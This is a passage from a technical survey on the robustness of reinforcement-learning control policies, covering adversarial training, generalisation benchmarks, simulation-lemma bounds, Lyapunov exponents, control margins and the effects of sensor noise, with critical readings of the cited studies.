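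The return this procedure finds is only an upper bound on the worst-case return, since a better-trained adversary might push it lower. The return also depends on the force limit the experimenter sets, because an adversary with enough force can defeat any policy.

### What the tests found

RARL uses the adversary in training as well. It updates the agent for a while against a frozen adversary, then updates the adversary against the frozen agent, and repeats. The 2017 tests compared it with plain TRPO on five simulated tasks (a cart-pole, a swimmer, a hopper, a two-legged walker and a half-cheetah), with 50 training runs per task.

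With no disturbance, the best RARL policies scored 5,444 on the half-cheetah and 5,854 on the walker, while the best TRPO policies scored 5,093 and 5,418. On the other three tasks, TRPO matched RARL or scored slightly higher. These are nominal returns, so they do not measure robustness.

The robustness results were reported in graphs, without a table of numbers. RARL policies held up better than the plain algorithm's policies against a new adversary trained on the frozen policy, which is unsurprising because they had trained against similar adversaries. The tests across different masses and frictions are better evidence, since neither method had trained on altered values. RARL kept higher returns over most combinations. It did not keep this advantage over a plain algorithm in every later comparison, as the RRLS results show.

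In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) separated small changes from large ones by making three versions of each of six tasks. In the deterministic version (D), every parameter has its usual value. In the random version (R), each episode draws each parameter from a range around its usual value, and in the extreme version (E), from outside that range. The hopper's motor power, for example, is 0.75 in D, between 0.60 and 0.90 in R, and either 0.40 to 0.60 or 0.90 to 1.10 in E.

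Packer and colleagues counted successes instead of adding up rewards. The hopper had to cover 20 metres, and the cart-pole had to stay up for 195 of 200 steps. "Interpolation" was the success rate of agents trained and tested on R. "Extrapolation" was the geometric mean of three success rates: trained on D and tested on R, trained on D and tested on E, and trained on R and tested on E. A success rate of zero in any of the three makes the whole extrapolation score zero.

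They tested two plain algorithms, PPO and A2C (advantage actor-critic, which trains a policy network alongside one that estimates returns), and combined each with two special methods. One was EPOpt. The other, RL², uses a network whose memory carries over from one episode to the next, so that the agent can adapt. These were the average success rates over the six tasks, in per cent:

| Algorithm | Default (D to D) | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
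|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| PPO | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
| RL² with PPO | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |

(The RL² rows use networks with memory and the others use networks without.)

Packer and colleagues concluded that plain algorithms generalised better than specialised ones. That is true of the specialised methods as a group, but much of the difference comes from methods that never learned the task. EPOpt with A2C succeeded in only 2.5 per cent of episodes in the unaltered environment, and we can learn little about robustness to other motor powers from a policy that can't hop at the normal one. EPOpt did train successfully with PPO and a network without memory, and there it beat plain PPO on both measures. The gain came from the three tasks in which the agent can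 vary its force continuously, and on the other three it did worse than PPO. I read the result as a warning that specialised methods are harder to train, not as evidence that they don't make policies robust.

The size of the drop also varied widely between tasks. A2C on the cart-pole had a perfect score on interpolation and 93.6 per cent on extrapolation, while PPO on the hopper fell from 85.5 per cent in the default setting to 39.7 on interpolation and 10.4 on extrapolation. Some drop was expected, because Packer and colleagues had chosen the ranges by hand so that policies trained on D would struggle in R and fail in E.

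Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared several kinds of change at several strengths. They trained 12 policies for each setting and tested each policy in 20 episodes. These are the mean returns of PPO on the two-legged walker:

| Change in the test | Training | Strength 0 | Strength 0.2 | Strength 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
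| Parameters altered once per episode | Unperturbed | 3,725 | 3,229 | 2,462 |
| Parameters altered once per episode | Strength 0.2 | 3,418 | 2,985 | 2,468 |
| Parameters redrawn at every step | Unperturbed | 3,756 | 3,134 | 2,529 |
| Parameters redrawn at every step | Strength 0.2 | 3,762 | 3,225 | 2,660 |
| Noise on the motors | Unperturbed | 3,679 | 2,096 | 920 |
| Noise on the motors | Strength 0.2 | 3,597 | 3,044 | 1,952 |

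The parameters were the walker's mass, friction, gravity and a horizontal wind. At strength 0.4, altering them reduced the ordinary policies' return by about a third and motor noise reduced it by three quarters, though the two strength scales aren't comparable.

Training with motor noise more than doubled the agent's return under noise twice as strong as it had met in training. Training with random parameters, or domain randomisation, brought no clear benefit on the walker, where the differences were smaller than the spread between runs, but it tended to help across all five tasks. Rajeswaran and colleagues had seen a large benefit on the hopper, so it seems unwise to expect the same gain on every robot.

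Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a high return in training predicts robustness. They compared seven variants of PPO on each task and scored robustness by the area under the degradation curve. For the three kinds of change in the table, 13 of the 15 correlations between training return and robustness were negative. They concluded that choosing algorithms by training return will often pick the least robust one. With only seven variants, however, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 in magnitude before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and only one of the 15 did (−0.84, for motor noise on the half-cheetah). The data still count against assuming that the variant with the highest training return is the most robust.

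More recently, Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested policies that learn only from recorded data. In *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, they trained a hopper policy with an existing method, IGDF, on a mixture of recordings from the target robot and from a version with restricted joints. They then restricted the target robot's joints at three strengths. The policy lost 40.9 per cent of its performance at the medium strength and 72.4 per cent at the hard one. A policy trained on only a tenth of the target recordings lost more at every strength.

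Their own method, DROCO, plans for the worst of several predicted next states whenever it learns from the other robot's recordings. On the half-cheetah it was compared with IGDF and a third method, OTDF:

| Change in the test | DROCO | OTDF | IGDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joints restricted, easy | 19.3% lost | over 50% lost | over 50% lost |
| Body shape altered, easy | 42.1% lost | 62.4% lost | 78.9% lost |
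| Next state moved to a bad one nearby, strongest setting | 37.9% lost | 73.6% lost | 84.0% lost |

OTDF started higher than DROCO (79.6 against 67.4), but after the easy change of body shape DROCO had about 39 points left and OTDF about 30, so DROCO also leads in points. For the last row, the experimenters replaced each next state with the state in a small neighbourhood with the lowest estimated value. Changes to a real robot's body need not produce such jumps, so this tests a mathematical worst case more than wear and tear.

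### Calculating the loss instead

All of these tests need many runs, and each covers only the changes that someone tried. Calculating the loss from the size of the change would be much better. The simulation lemma is a standard inequality for this, and its proof is short.

Let $P$ be the nominal transition rule and $P'$ the altered one. The total-variation distance between two probability distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, which is also the share of probability that must move to turn one into the other. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest such distance between $P(\cdot \mid s, a)$ and $P'(\cdot \mid s, a)$ over all states and actions. Rewards lie between 0 and $R$ and are the same under both rules. Let $V(s)$ and $V'(s)$ be the expected discounted returns of the same policy from state $s$ under $P$ and $P'$, and let $\Delta$ be the largest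 difference between them over all states.

The reward for the current step is the same under both rules, so it cancels:

$$V(s) - V'(s) = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\Bigl[\sum_{s'} (P - P')(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s') + \sum_{s'} P'(s' \mid s, a)\,\bigl(V(s') - V'(s')\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The second sum is an average of differences that are at most $\Delta$, so it is at most $\Delta$ itself. The first sum is the effect of sending the agent to different next states. Every value of $V$ lies between 0 and $R/(1-\gamma)$, and at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability has moved, so this sum is at most $\varepsilon R/(1-\gamma)$. Together,

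$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma \varepsilon R}{1-\gamma} + \gamma \Delta, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \Delta \le \frac{\gamma \varepsilon R}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound on the loss is $99R$, and the greatest possible value is $R/(1-\gamma) = 100R$. A policy that achieved this maximum in the simulator is therefore guaranteed to keep at least one per cent of its value when the transition probabilities change by one per cent.

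Some of this is the fault of the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that it lets a fresh share $\varepsilon$ of the probability go astray at every step, until more than all of it has gone. They track how much probability the two rules still have in common after $t$ steps, which is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^t$, and get

$$\Delta \le \frac{R}{1-\gamma} - \frac{R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

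(They measure the change as the full sum of absolute differences, which is $2\varepsilon$ here.) For the same numbers, the loss is now at most about $49.7R$, half the greatest possible value.

Lobel and Parr also construct a case that reaches this bound exactly, so the bound cannot be tightened without more information. As an illustration, consider a cart-pole whose pole never falls in the nominal environment but falls with probability 0.01 at every step in the altered one, whatever the agent does. This one per cent change in the dynamics lowers the expected return over an undiscounted episode of 500 steps from 500 to about 99.

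The bounds are weaker still for most simulated robots, because a deterministic simulator gives a single next state with probability 1. If the altered physics changes that state at all, the old and new distributions do not overlap and $\varepsilon = 1$, so a pole one per cent longer gets the same bound as a pole ten times longer. The simple bound is then $9{,}900R$. The tight bound is $99R$, which allows for the loss of every reward except the first, because the agent collects that one before the dynamics have any effect.

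### Measuring how far the state moves

The obvious fix is to measure how far the next state has moved instead of whether it has moved. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) does this for continuous states by replacing total variation with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. For two deterministic rules, this is the distance $w$ between the two next states.

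The derivation goes through as before, except that one now needs to know how much the value changes when the state moves a little. If it changes by at most $L_V$ per unit of distance, the first sum is at most $L_V w$, and

$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma L_V w}{1-\gamma}.$$

A small change in the physics now gives a small bound, provided that $L_V$ is a modest number. Whether it is depends on the closed loop, meaning the policy and the environment running together. Suppose one step of the closed loop stretches the distance between two nearby states by a factor of at most $L$, and the reward changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance. After $t$ steps the two states are at most $L^t$ times as far apart, so

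$$L_V \le K \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} (\gamma L)^t = \frac{K}{1-\gamma L},$$

but only if $\gamma L < 1$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this allows a stretch of 1 per cent a step. At 5 per cent a step the sum is infinite and the bound is gone again.

One can see the trouble directly by following the error. If the altered physics adds an error of at most $\eta$ at each step and the closed loop stretches what is already there, the distance between the old and new trajectories after $T$ steps is at most

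$$\eta\,\bigl(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{T-1}\bigr) = \eta\,\frac{L^T - 1}{L - 1}.$$

Take an error of one millionth per step and 200 steps:

| Change in distance per step | Largest possible error after 200 steps |
|---|---|
| Shrinks by 5% | 0.00002 |
| Stays the same | 0.0002 |
| Grows by 5% | 0.35 |

If the state is a pole's angle in radians, 0.35 is about 20 degrees, which is past the 12 degrees at which the cart-pole episode ends. The physics was the same to within one part in a million per step in all three rows. The outcome depends on whether the policy corrects small deviations or amplifies them.

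The 0.35 is a worst case, which assumes that every error points in the direction that grows fastest and every state stretches distances by the full 5 per cent. A real closed loop may amplify errors in some states and correct them in others. The largest stretch can also be infinite. For example, a cart-pole policy that only pushes left or right will push in opposite directions in two almost identical states on either side of its switching point. Researchers can measure an average rate of growth, which would be more informative.

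### Lyapunov exponents of trained controllers

That average rate is the largest Lyapunov exponent, $\lambda$. Start two copies of the system a tiny distance $D_0$ apart, let them run, and call the distance after $t$ steps $D_t$. Over a long run,

$$D_t \approx D_0\, e^{\lambda t}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \lambda \approx \frac{\ln (D_t / D_0)}{t}.$$

The exact exponent is the limit of the second expression as $D_0$ goes to zero and then $t$ goes to infinity. The copies converge if $\lambda$ is negative and separate exponentially if it is positive. For example, growth of 5 per cent a step corresponds to $\lambda = \ln 1.05 \approx 0.049$. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains that when $\lambda$ is positive, the Lyapunov time, $1/\lambda$, is roughly how long predictions of the state stay useful.

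*Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Young and Pugeault, 2024) measured the exponents of trained policies on seven deterministic tasks. Three were simple (moving a point mass, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging the pole up before balancing it) and four were harder (making a two-legged walker stand, walk or run, and making a cheetah run). Young and Pugeault trained three policies per task with each of SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, which learns a model of the environment and trains its policy on predicted trajectories. They also included a controller that does nothing.

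For each policy, they placed displacements of 0.0001 around a starting state, one for each dimension, and followed them for 1,000 steps. Every ten steps they rescaled the displacements and made them perpendicular again, because otherwise all of them would end up pointing in the direction of fastest growth. Averaging the logarithm of each displacement's growth gives the Lyapunov exponents. They repeated this from 20 starting states.

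The idle controller had a largest Lyapunov exponent of about zero on every task, so the instability found with the trained policies comes from those policies and not from the robots alone. On the three simple tasks, this exponent was negative for SAC and TD3 and slightly positive for Dreamer V3. On the four harder tasks, it was positive for all three algorithms, while the sum of all the exponents was negative. Nearby trajectories therefore separate but stay within a bounded region, which usually indicates chaos.

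In one example, SAC controlled the walking robot from starting positions that differed only in torso angle, by up to 0.0005 degrees. The runs diverged after about 50 steps and ended with noticeably different total rewards.

As a remedy, Young and Pugeault added a penalty to Dreamer V3's training. From each state the learned model predicts three possible futures, and the policy pays for the spread between them, so it learns to prefer actions after which the predictions stay close together. The rewards below are out of a possible 1,000:

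| Task | Reward, plain | Reward, with penalty | Exponent, plain | Exponent, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 870 | 881 | 0.033 | −0.028 |
| Cart-pole, balance | 979 | 971 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| Cart-pole, swing up | 781 | 866 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| Walker, stand | 973 | 962 | 0.169 | 0.065 |
| Walker, walk | 949 | 951 | 0.161 | 0.141 |
| Walker, run | 646 | 698 | 0.135 | 0.111 |
| Cheetah, run | 738 | 675 | 0.034 | 0.028 |

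The penalty lowered the exponent on six of the seven tasks, but made it negative only on the point mass. The penalty also relies on the learned model, and where the model predicts badly, the spread between its predictions is a poor estimate of how fast real trajectories separate. *GIFT* (2026) reports a larger effect from fine-tuning trained SAC and PPO policies with an extra reward for stability. The exponents, measured from 100 starting states, fell to about a tenth of their previous values.

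An exponent of 0.169 means that distances grow by 18 per cent a step, so an error of one millionth reaches full size, say a distance of 1, after about 82 steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the rewards after step 82 carry 44 per cent of the weight in the discounted return, and the error could affect all of that. Making the initial error a thousand times smaller would delay this by only 41 steps. The calculation therefore gives no useful bound for such a policy, however accurate the simulator.

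A policy with a large exponent can still do well. The standing walker had the largest exponent in the table and scored 973 out of 1,000. Many different trajectories can be equally good because the reward depends on only part of the state. In the walking task for a simulated humanoid, for instance, it depends on the height, angle and speed of the torso, as *GIFT* notes, and not on the rest of the body. Young and Pugeault computed a separate exponent for the rewards and found it negative on the three simple tasks, even for Dreamer V3, whose states drifted apart there. It was positive on the four harder tasks.

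Young and Pugeault displaced the state once and did not change the physics, so their measurements only partly cover changed dynamics. The exponent carries over to tiny changes in the physics, which act like a fresh displacement at every step. It does not carry over to a large change such as doubling the length of the pole, because the policy and the longer pole form a new closed loop with its own exponent, which would have to be measured separately.

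### Margins in control engineering

Control engineers have long measured how much change a controller tolerates. The upper gain margin is the largest factor by which one can multiply the strength of the control loop before it becomes unstable. On a robot, such an increase could represent a motor that pushes harder than expected. The delay margin is the longest delay the loop tolerates. Both margins resemble the score $\delta^\star$, the largest perturbation at which a policy still meets a requirement, except that the requirement is stability rather than a certain return.

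For a linear system with one input and one output, engineers calculate these margins from the system's response to different frequencies. If $G$ is that response and $\omega_{pc}$ is the frequency at which the output lags by half a cycle, the gain margin in decibels is

$$20 \log_{10} \frac{1}{|G(j\omega_{pc})|},$$

as *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) sets out in its list of criteria for judging controllers. A response of one half at that frequency gives about 6 decibels, so the loop tolerates a doubling of its strength. A neural network isn't linear, and the formula doesn't apply to it directly.

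Researchers have tried to measure the margins instead. *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2019) describes an experiment that needs no model of the system. The experimenter starts the system near its resting point, feeds the policy observations that are $d$ steps old, and checks whether the system settles. If it does, the delay margin is larger than $d$. *A Domain-Knowledge-Aided Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Flight Control Design* (2019) numerically computes the gain and delay that a learned autopilot tolerates. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) enforces a chosen margin during training. After each learning step, the algorithm checks whether the new network satisfies the margin and corrects the network if it doesn't.

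A delay margin measured near a resting point may not hold when the controller operates away from it. *Aggressive Online Control of a Quadrotor via Deep Network Representations* (2019) found a delay margin of 63.8 milliseconds for a neural-network controller of a small four-rotor aircraft, but that figure applies mostly to hovering. In simulated flights with delays of 0, 18 and 36 milliseconds, the controller became less stable as the delay grew, until it could neither follow its planned path nor hover at the end.

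## Noisy observations

A sensor error makes the agent choose an action suited to the wrong state, although the physics is unchanged. The action still affects the real system, so the next state differs from what it would have been without the error, and the next observation is taken from that state.

### How a reading error becomes a state error

An agent's mistakes change what it observes next, and the harm they do depends on whether the agent corrects them before they grow. Counting mistakes therefore isn't enough to evaluate an agent, although it works for an image classifier, whose mistakes don't affect which image it gets next.

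Let a single number $x$ stand for how far the system is from where it should be. Left alone, $x$ grows by 5 per cent a step, and at each step the policy removes a tenth of what it reads. If the reading is off by $n_t$, then

$$x_{t+1} = 1.05\,x_t - 0.1\,(x_t + n_t) = 0.95\,x_t - 0.1\,n_t.$$

A single error of size 1 therefore shifts the state by only 0.1, and the shift then fades by 5 per cent a step. Errors that keep pointing the same way add up:

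| Error in the reading | Effect on $x$ |
|---|---|
| Size 1 for two steps, then none | Shift of 0.2 at most |
| Independent at each step, standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 0.32 |
| Correlation 0.9 from step to step, standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 1.15 |
| Constant, size 1 | Lasting shift of 2 |

The constant error has about six times the effect of independent noise of the same size, because independent errors mostly cancel before the state has moved far. Reporting only the noise's standard deviation therefore omits much of what determines the result.

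Fan and Obst (2026), in *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy*, measured how action errors build up in a simulated robot arm that defends an air-hockey goal. They trained small networks to copy the actions of a larger one, the teacher. One copy trained only on the teacher's games saved 67.1 per cent of shots, because its small errors led to positions that the teacher had never been in. Fan and Obst then recorded the positions that the copies reached and trained again using the actions the teacher would have taken there, which raised the save rate to 98.7 per cent.

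### Offsets and drifting errors

A miscalibrated camera produces a constant offset. Pei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand*, compared this kind of error with independent noise on a simulated robot hand that puts the cap on a marker pen. The policy was trained with independent noise in its position readings, with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and earned a reward of about 1,280. Raising the noise to 3 cm reduced the reward to 964. Keeping the noise at 1 cm and adding a constant offset of 3 cm reduced it to 671, although the typical size of the error was almost the same (3.2 cm against 3). A policy that relied on joint angles, with no observations of the objects, earned 338. In a similar task with a syringe, large offsets made the policy that used object observations do worse than the one without them.

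Errors that drift are harder to test fairly. In *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore (2026) trained agents under noise of the form $z_t = \alpha z_{t-1} + \epsilon_t$, where $\epsilon_t$ is independent with standard deviation 1. A larger $\alpha$ makes the noise change more slowly. Over six tasks and up to three algorithms per task, rewards fell significantly in 13 of 16 combinations. But the standard deviation of $z_t$ is $1/\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}$, which reaches 2.3 at $\alpha = 0.9$, so the slower noise was also larger. Isolating the effect of correlation would require shrinking $\epsilon_t$ as $\alpha$ grows.

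The shape of the noise distribution matters less, but it can mislead a reader who compares two papers. Uniform errors of up to 0.05 in either direction have a standard deviation of 0.029. Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 are larger than 0.05 in either direction about a third of the time, and with four independent sensors, at least one error is that large in 78 per cent of steps.

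### Metres and radians

Many tests add noise of the same standard deviation to every sensor. On the cart-pole that means the same number of metres, metres per second, radians and radians per second. Take a cart whose motor can push with any force, and a simple linear controller that balances the pole with a push, in newtons, of

$$F = x + 2\dot{x} + 30\,\theta + 6\,\dot{\theta},$$

where $x$ is the cart's position and $\theta$ the angle of the pole. An error of 0.05 in one reading changes the push as follows:

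| Reading | Error | Change in push |
|---|---|---|
| Cart position | 0.05 m | 0.05 N |
| Cart velocity | 0.05 m/s | 0.1 N |
| Pole angle | 0.05 rad | 1.5 N |
| Pole's angular velocity | 0.05 rad/s | 0.3 N |

The angle error has thirty times the effect of the position error. With independent noise of 0.05 on all four readings, the angle accounts for 96 per cent of the variance of the push, so adding noise to all the sensors tests almost entirely the effect of noise in the angle sensor.

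A constant error shifts where the cart comes to rest. At rest the push must be zero, so if the angle reads 0.05 too high, the cart settles at $x = -1.5$ metres to cancel the error. If the position reads 0.05 too high, the cart settles 5 centimetres from the centre, which hardly matters.

Trained networks show a similar imbalance. In *Quantifying First-Order Markov Violations in Noisy Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore (2025) removed one reading at a time and trained PPO on the rest. Without the cart's position, the agent did nearly as well as it did with every reading, but its returns fell sharply without the pole's angle or angular velocity. In Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-link pendulum, it still did fairly well whichever reading was removed.

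It is better to set the noise for each sensor separately, ideally from a real sensor's errors. Pei and colleagues used 1 cm for object positions and 0.01 radians for joint angles. They also covered parts of stationary objects and measured how far the camera's position estimates moved. Most valid estimates stayed within 1.5 cm, but when much of an object was covered, the camera system sometimes made large errors or lost the object. Gaussian noise of 1 cm doesn't represent these failures.

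### Five disturbances on one cart-pole

Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) made the most systematic comparison of time patterns in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*. They trained PPO, SAC, RARL and RAP on a cart-pole with a continuously variable push. RAP (robust adversarial reinforcement learning with adversarial populations) extends RARL by using a group of adversaries instead of one. They trained the agents without the test disturbances, then disturbed the readings, the motor's force or the pole itself, which they tapped at the top.

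Each test consisted of 25 episodes of at most 250 steps, always from the same starting state. The score was

$$\frac{1}{25} \sum_{j=1}^{25} \frac{1}{L_j} \sum_{i} e^{-J_i},$$

where $L_j$ is the length of episode $j$ and $J_i$ is a cost that grows with the distance from the upright, centred position and with the force used. A perfect step earns 1.

They used five patterns: white noise (independent at every time step), a step that switches on early and stays on, an impulse lasting two time steps, a sawtooth wave and a triangle wave.

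| Pattern | Taps on the pole | Force on the cart | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | Steady fall as noise grows | Little harm | Little harm |
| Step | Large fall at low magnitudes | PPO near ideal up to about 5 N | Steep fall once the pole drops |
| Impulse | Sudden failure above a threshold | Sudden failure above a threshold | Almost none, even when very large |
| Sawtooth | Low scores for all | PPO loses little, SAC more | Quick fall to zero |
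| Triangle | Slightly lower than sawtooth | Slightly lower than sawtooth | Fall to zero at smaller amplitudes |

The results in the readings column fit the one-number example. White noise largely cancels out and a two-step impulse ends before the state has moved far, while a slow wave pushes in one direction for many steps. The waves also seem to have contained an offset. Glossop (2022) explains in *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, a longer account of the experiments, that each wave ran from a starting value to its full height in one direction and back. If it started at zero, the average error was half the height of the wave. The waves raised the cart's readings and lowered the pole's, so the experiments tested one of the sixteen possible combinations of signs for the four sensors.

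Glossop and colleagues concluded that agents withstand disturbed actions better than disturbed readings or dynamics. But motor noise is measured in newtons and sensor noise in a mixture of metres and radians, so the two have no common scale. Glossop's agents coped with white noise of 4 N on the motor and 0.15 on the readings. For the linear controller above, noise of 0.15 on every reading would vary the force by about 4.6 N, so the two tests may have been about equally severe. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) reports the opposite order for a simulated robot that navigates by laser range readings, with action noise doing more damage than sensor noise "at matched levels". But the levels were a standard deviation for the sensors and a probability of a random action for the motors, so equal numbers do not make the two kinds of noise equally severe.

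The score also has a fault. It divides by the length of the episode, so it does not penalize an agent for failing early. An agent that averages 0.9 for 20 steps and then drops the pole scores higher than one that balances it for all 250 steps at an average of 0.8. Glossop found that SAC sometimes scored well under strong disturbances because it failed quickly.

### Did robust training help?

By this measure, the two adversarially trained algorithms did about as well as the plain ones, and PPO came first most often. The rankings within a test are uncertain. For example, under white noise on the motor, RAP ranks first in the paper but RARL ranks first in Glossop's longer account.

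A supplement to the paper reports more favourable results for other robust methods. It measures the root-mean-square distance from the goal state, so lower is better. With noise on both readings and actions, plain PPO had an error of 2.53 ± 5.96, compared with 0.18 without noise. PPO with domain randomisation, which varied the masses and the pole length in training, had errors between 0.35 and 0.63, depending on how widely they varied. Training on altered physics therefore seems to have helped against noise that was absent from training. The large spread for plain PPO suggests that it usually performed adequately but occasionally failed badly.

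WCPG (worst-case policy gradient), which is built on SAC and optimises the CVaR of returns, also did well. In a separate comparison, its errors under the combined noise ranged from 0.32 to 0.65, while plain PPO's was 2.14. But the best result came at $\alpha = 1$, where CVaR equals the mean and the method is no longer risk-averse. The advantage over PPO must therefore come from something else, perhaps SAC or learning the spread of returns.

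All the observation tests used one balancing task with four readings and one starting state. In the step, impulse and wave tests, running 25 episodes may add little information over running one, because every episode is identical if the policy acts without randomness. The study is good evidence that the time pattern of an error can matter more than its size, but weak evidence that white noise is harmless, even for balancing a pole. Venkatesh and colleagues' DQN agents lost two fifths of their return to small random errors, although those agents could only push left or right at full force, which may make a wrong reading more harmful.

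### Training with the noise switched on

An obvious remedy is to add noise during training. Glossop and colleagues trained PPO and RAP agents for a million steps at several levels of white noise. With noise on the readings, any noise in training cut the score to nearly zero, whatever the noise level in the test. With noise on the pole, the score fell gradually as training noise increased, though there was a small gain when the test was also very noisy. With noise on the motor, it mostly stayed the same. Training PPO for up to two million steps didn't help, but they tried this only with noise on the pole, so slow learning could still explain the collapse under noisy readings.

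In Mysore's 2025 cart-pole tests, by contrast, PPO learned almost as well as usual with noise of standard deviation 0.14 on a single reading. Learning suffered only when the standard deviation reached 1, which is 57 degrees for the pole's angle.

Observation noise also lowers scores on harder tasks. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained SAC on three simulated robots, with five training runs per setting. Mild observation noise greatly reduced the final scores of a running four-legged robot and a walking humanoid, while noise on the actions had a noticeable effect only at higher levels. Some of the loss is unavoidable because noisy readings give the agent less information about its state. Comparing training methods at the same noise level can show how much of the loss comes from poor learning. Resetting the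 networks' weights every 200,000 steps, while keeping the recorded experience, improved the scores on both robots at most noise levels, so some of the loss was avoidable. Averaged over all three tasks, the advantage of resetting grew with the noise. On the humanoid, however, the methods scored about the same at the highest noise level, a standard deviation of 0.05.

One cause is that the networks estimating returns can become inaccurate. On the four-legged robot at the highest noise level, plain SAC's estimates grew out of control and training never recovered. *Data-assimilated model-informed reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a similar failure in an agent trained with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient, the forerunner of TD3) to stabilise a simulated system with 64 sensors. The agent succeeded with noise of up to 5 per cent, but value learning failed from 10 per cent. Each update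 compares the estimate at one state with the estimate at the next, and the noise corrupts both.

Training with noise can still work when the agent learns well despite it. Pei and colleagues trained with noise on every reading, and their marker policy kept about three quarters of its reward when the position noise tripled.

### Which algorithms lose least

*An Atari Model Zoo* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) reports an early comparison of agents trained by seven algorithms, with three training runs each. The researchers added increasingly strong Gaussian noise to the screen images in 13 Atari games. Agents trained by algorithms that search for a policy directly lost a smaller share of their starting score than those trained by value-based algorithms like DQN. But the value-based agents started with higher scores and still scored higher overall with the noise, so the comparison doesn't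 show whether the smaller losses came from robustness or from lower starting scores.

The same problem affects newer results. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a bonus to SAC for behaviour that is easy to predict from what came before. The researchers tested it on eight simulated robot tasks with observation noise of standard deviation 0.02 to 0.1, using 20 training runs per method and 30 episodes per run. The new method had the highest average score with noise, but it already led without noise on several tasks, for example by 933 to 683 on a hopper that has to stand.

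On the standing walker task, SAC and the new method scored about the same without noise (985 and 983), and the new method scored higher with noise, which points to greater robustness. On the running cheetah task, the new method scored higher without noise (874 against SAC's 811) but about the same as SAC with noise.

These tests all draw the noise at random. An adversary that chooses errors of the same size can do much more harm.

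### Memory and filtering

A policy that receives only the current reading can't tell a sensor error from a real movement, but a policy with memory can compare readings over time. It can also keep acting when a reading is missing, which Fan and Obst's air-hockey task was designed to test. The robot saw the puck for 100 milliseconds and then lost sight of it for up to half a second. Many of the shots were paired so that the puck disappeared at nearly the same point but was heading for opposite sides of the goal. A policy without memory receives identical readings for both shots at that moment, so it must start with the same movement.

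These were the save rates with the puck hidden for 400 milliseconds, averaged over five training runs for each network except the teacher:

| Policy | Shots saved |
|---|---|
| No memory | 44.4% |
| Last ten readings of the puck (about 200 ms) | 86.0% |
| Memory updated by a linear rule | 98.3% |
| Memory updated by a GRU, a common nonlinear rule | 97.8% |
| Teacher | 98.2% |

To check that the teacher used its memory, the researchers erased that memory when the puck disappeared. The teacher's save rate in that test fell from 96.0 to 50.2 per cent.

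They then added independent noise of 5 mm to the visible puck positions, without retraining. While the puck stayed in view, every network they tested still saved about 98 per cent. With the puck hidden for 400 milliseconds, the linear memory saved 98.5 per cent and the GRU saved 92.9 per cent.

Noise does more harm when the puck is hidden because the policy has to extrapolate. A speed estimated from the last two positions, 20 milliseconds apart, would be off by about 35 cm per second, which produces a position error of 14 cm after 400 milliseconds. Fitting a straight line through all five visible positions reduces this error to about 3 cm. A good memory can average out noise in this way, but the experiment doesn't show whether the linear network did so or why the GRU did worse. Fan and Obst did not test drifting or constant errors, which averaging reduces much less.

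Other comparisons also favour memory when readings are incomplete. In *Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability* (2026), agents that chose drug doses for a simulated patient gained little from memory when they could see the whole state. When the experimenters hid one cell population and added noise to the rest, agents without memory did much worse and varied more between training runs. Because the experimenters made both changes at once, the result doesn't show how much memory helps against noise alone. *MEMBOT* (2025) cites earlier work in which policies with memory beat both memoryless policies and classical filters when sensors cut out, but points out that most tests omit failures lasting several steps.

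Engineers can also filter the readings before the policy receives them. On their real robot hand, Pei and colleagues discarded any position estimate that jumped more than 6 cm between camera frames or differed from the measured depth by more than 8 cm, and smoothed the rest. The policy completed 48 of 60 assemblies, compared with 2 of 60 when the hand replayed successful movements from the simulator without feedback. Imperfect readings were far better than none, but the trials did not compare filtered with unfiltered readings.

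Smoothing the readings also adds delay. The plain average of the last $n$ readings reduces independent noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, but it lags the system by $(n-1)/2$ steps. At 50 readings a second, averaging five readings more than halves the noise and adds a delay of 40 milliseconds, slightly more than the delay at which the four-rotor aircraft's controller failed.

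## The worst perturbation: attacks and certificates

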